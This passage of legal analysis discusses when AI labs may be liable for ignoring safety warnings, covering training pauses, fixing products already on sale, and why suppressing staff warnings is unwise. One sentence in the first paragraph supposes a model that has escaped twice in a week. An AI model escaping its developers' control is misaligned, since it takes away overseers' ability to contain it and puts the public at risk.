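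The argument for liability is strongest when the warning is specific and a pause would prevent the harm. If a model has escaped twice in a week and nobody knows how, the lab would find it very hard to defend a third escape in court. A training pause would give the lab time to find the flaw, and American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety measures as proof of earlier negligence.

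A general warning that AI could become uncontrollable doesn't make stopping the only legally safe choice. Labs have received such warnings for years, and if they stopped for each one, they would never train a model. Directors who record a decision to continue with better safeguards may be almost as safe from liability as if they had paused. The same decision is riskier for the company, because negligence and nuisance claims don't depend on whether the directors acted in good faith.

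To limit liability, a pause must also cover the activity that creates the danger. Stopping the next training run wouldn't help someone harmed by the version of ChatGPT already on sale, so it would do little to reduce OpenAI's exposure to the injury suits. For that, OpenAI would have to fix or withdraw the existing product. A lab that paused and then restarted without fixing anything might be worse off than if it had never paused, because the pause would show that it had taken the warning seriously.

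Even if written warnings create liability, discouraging staff from writing them would be a bad legal strategy. Destroying records can lead to court sanctions, SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, and directors who arrange not to hear bad news repeat the mistake Blue Bell's board made.
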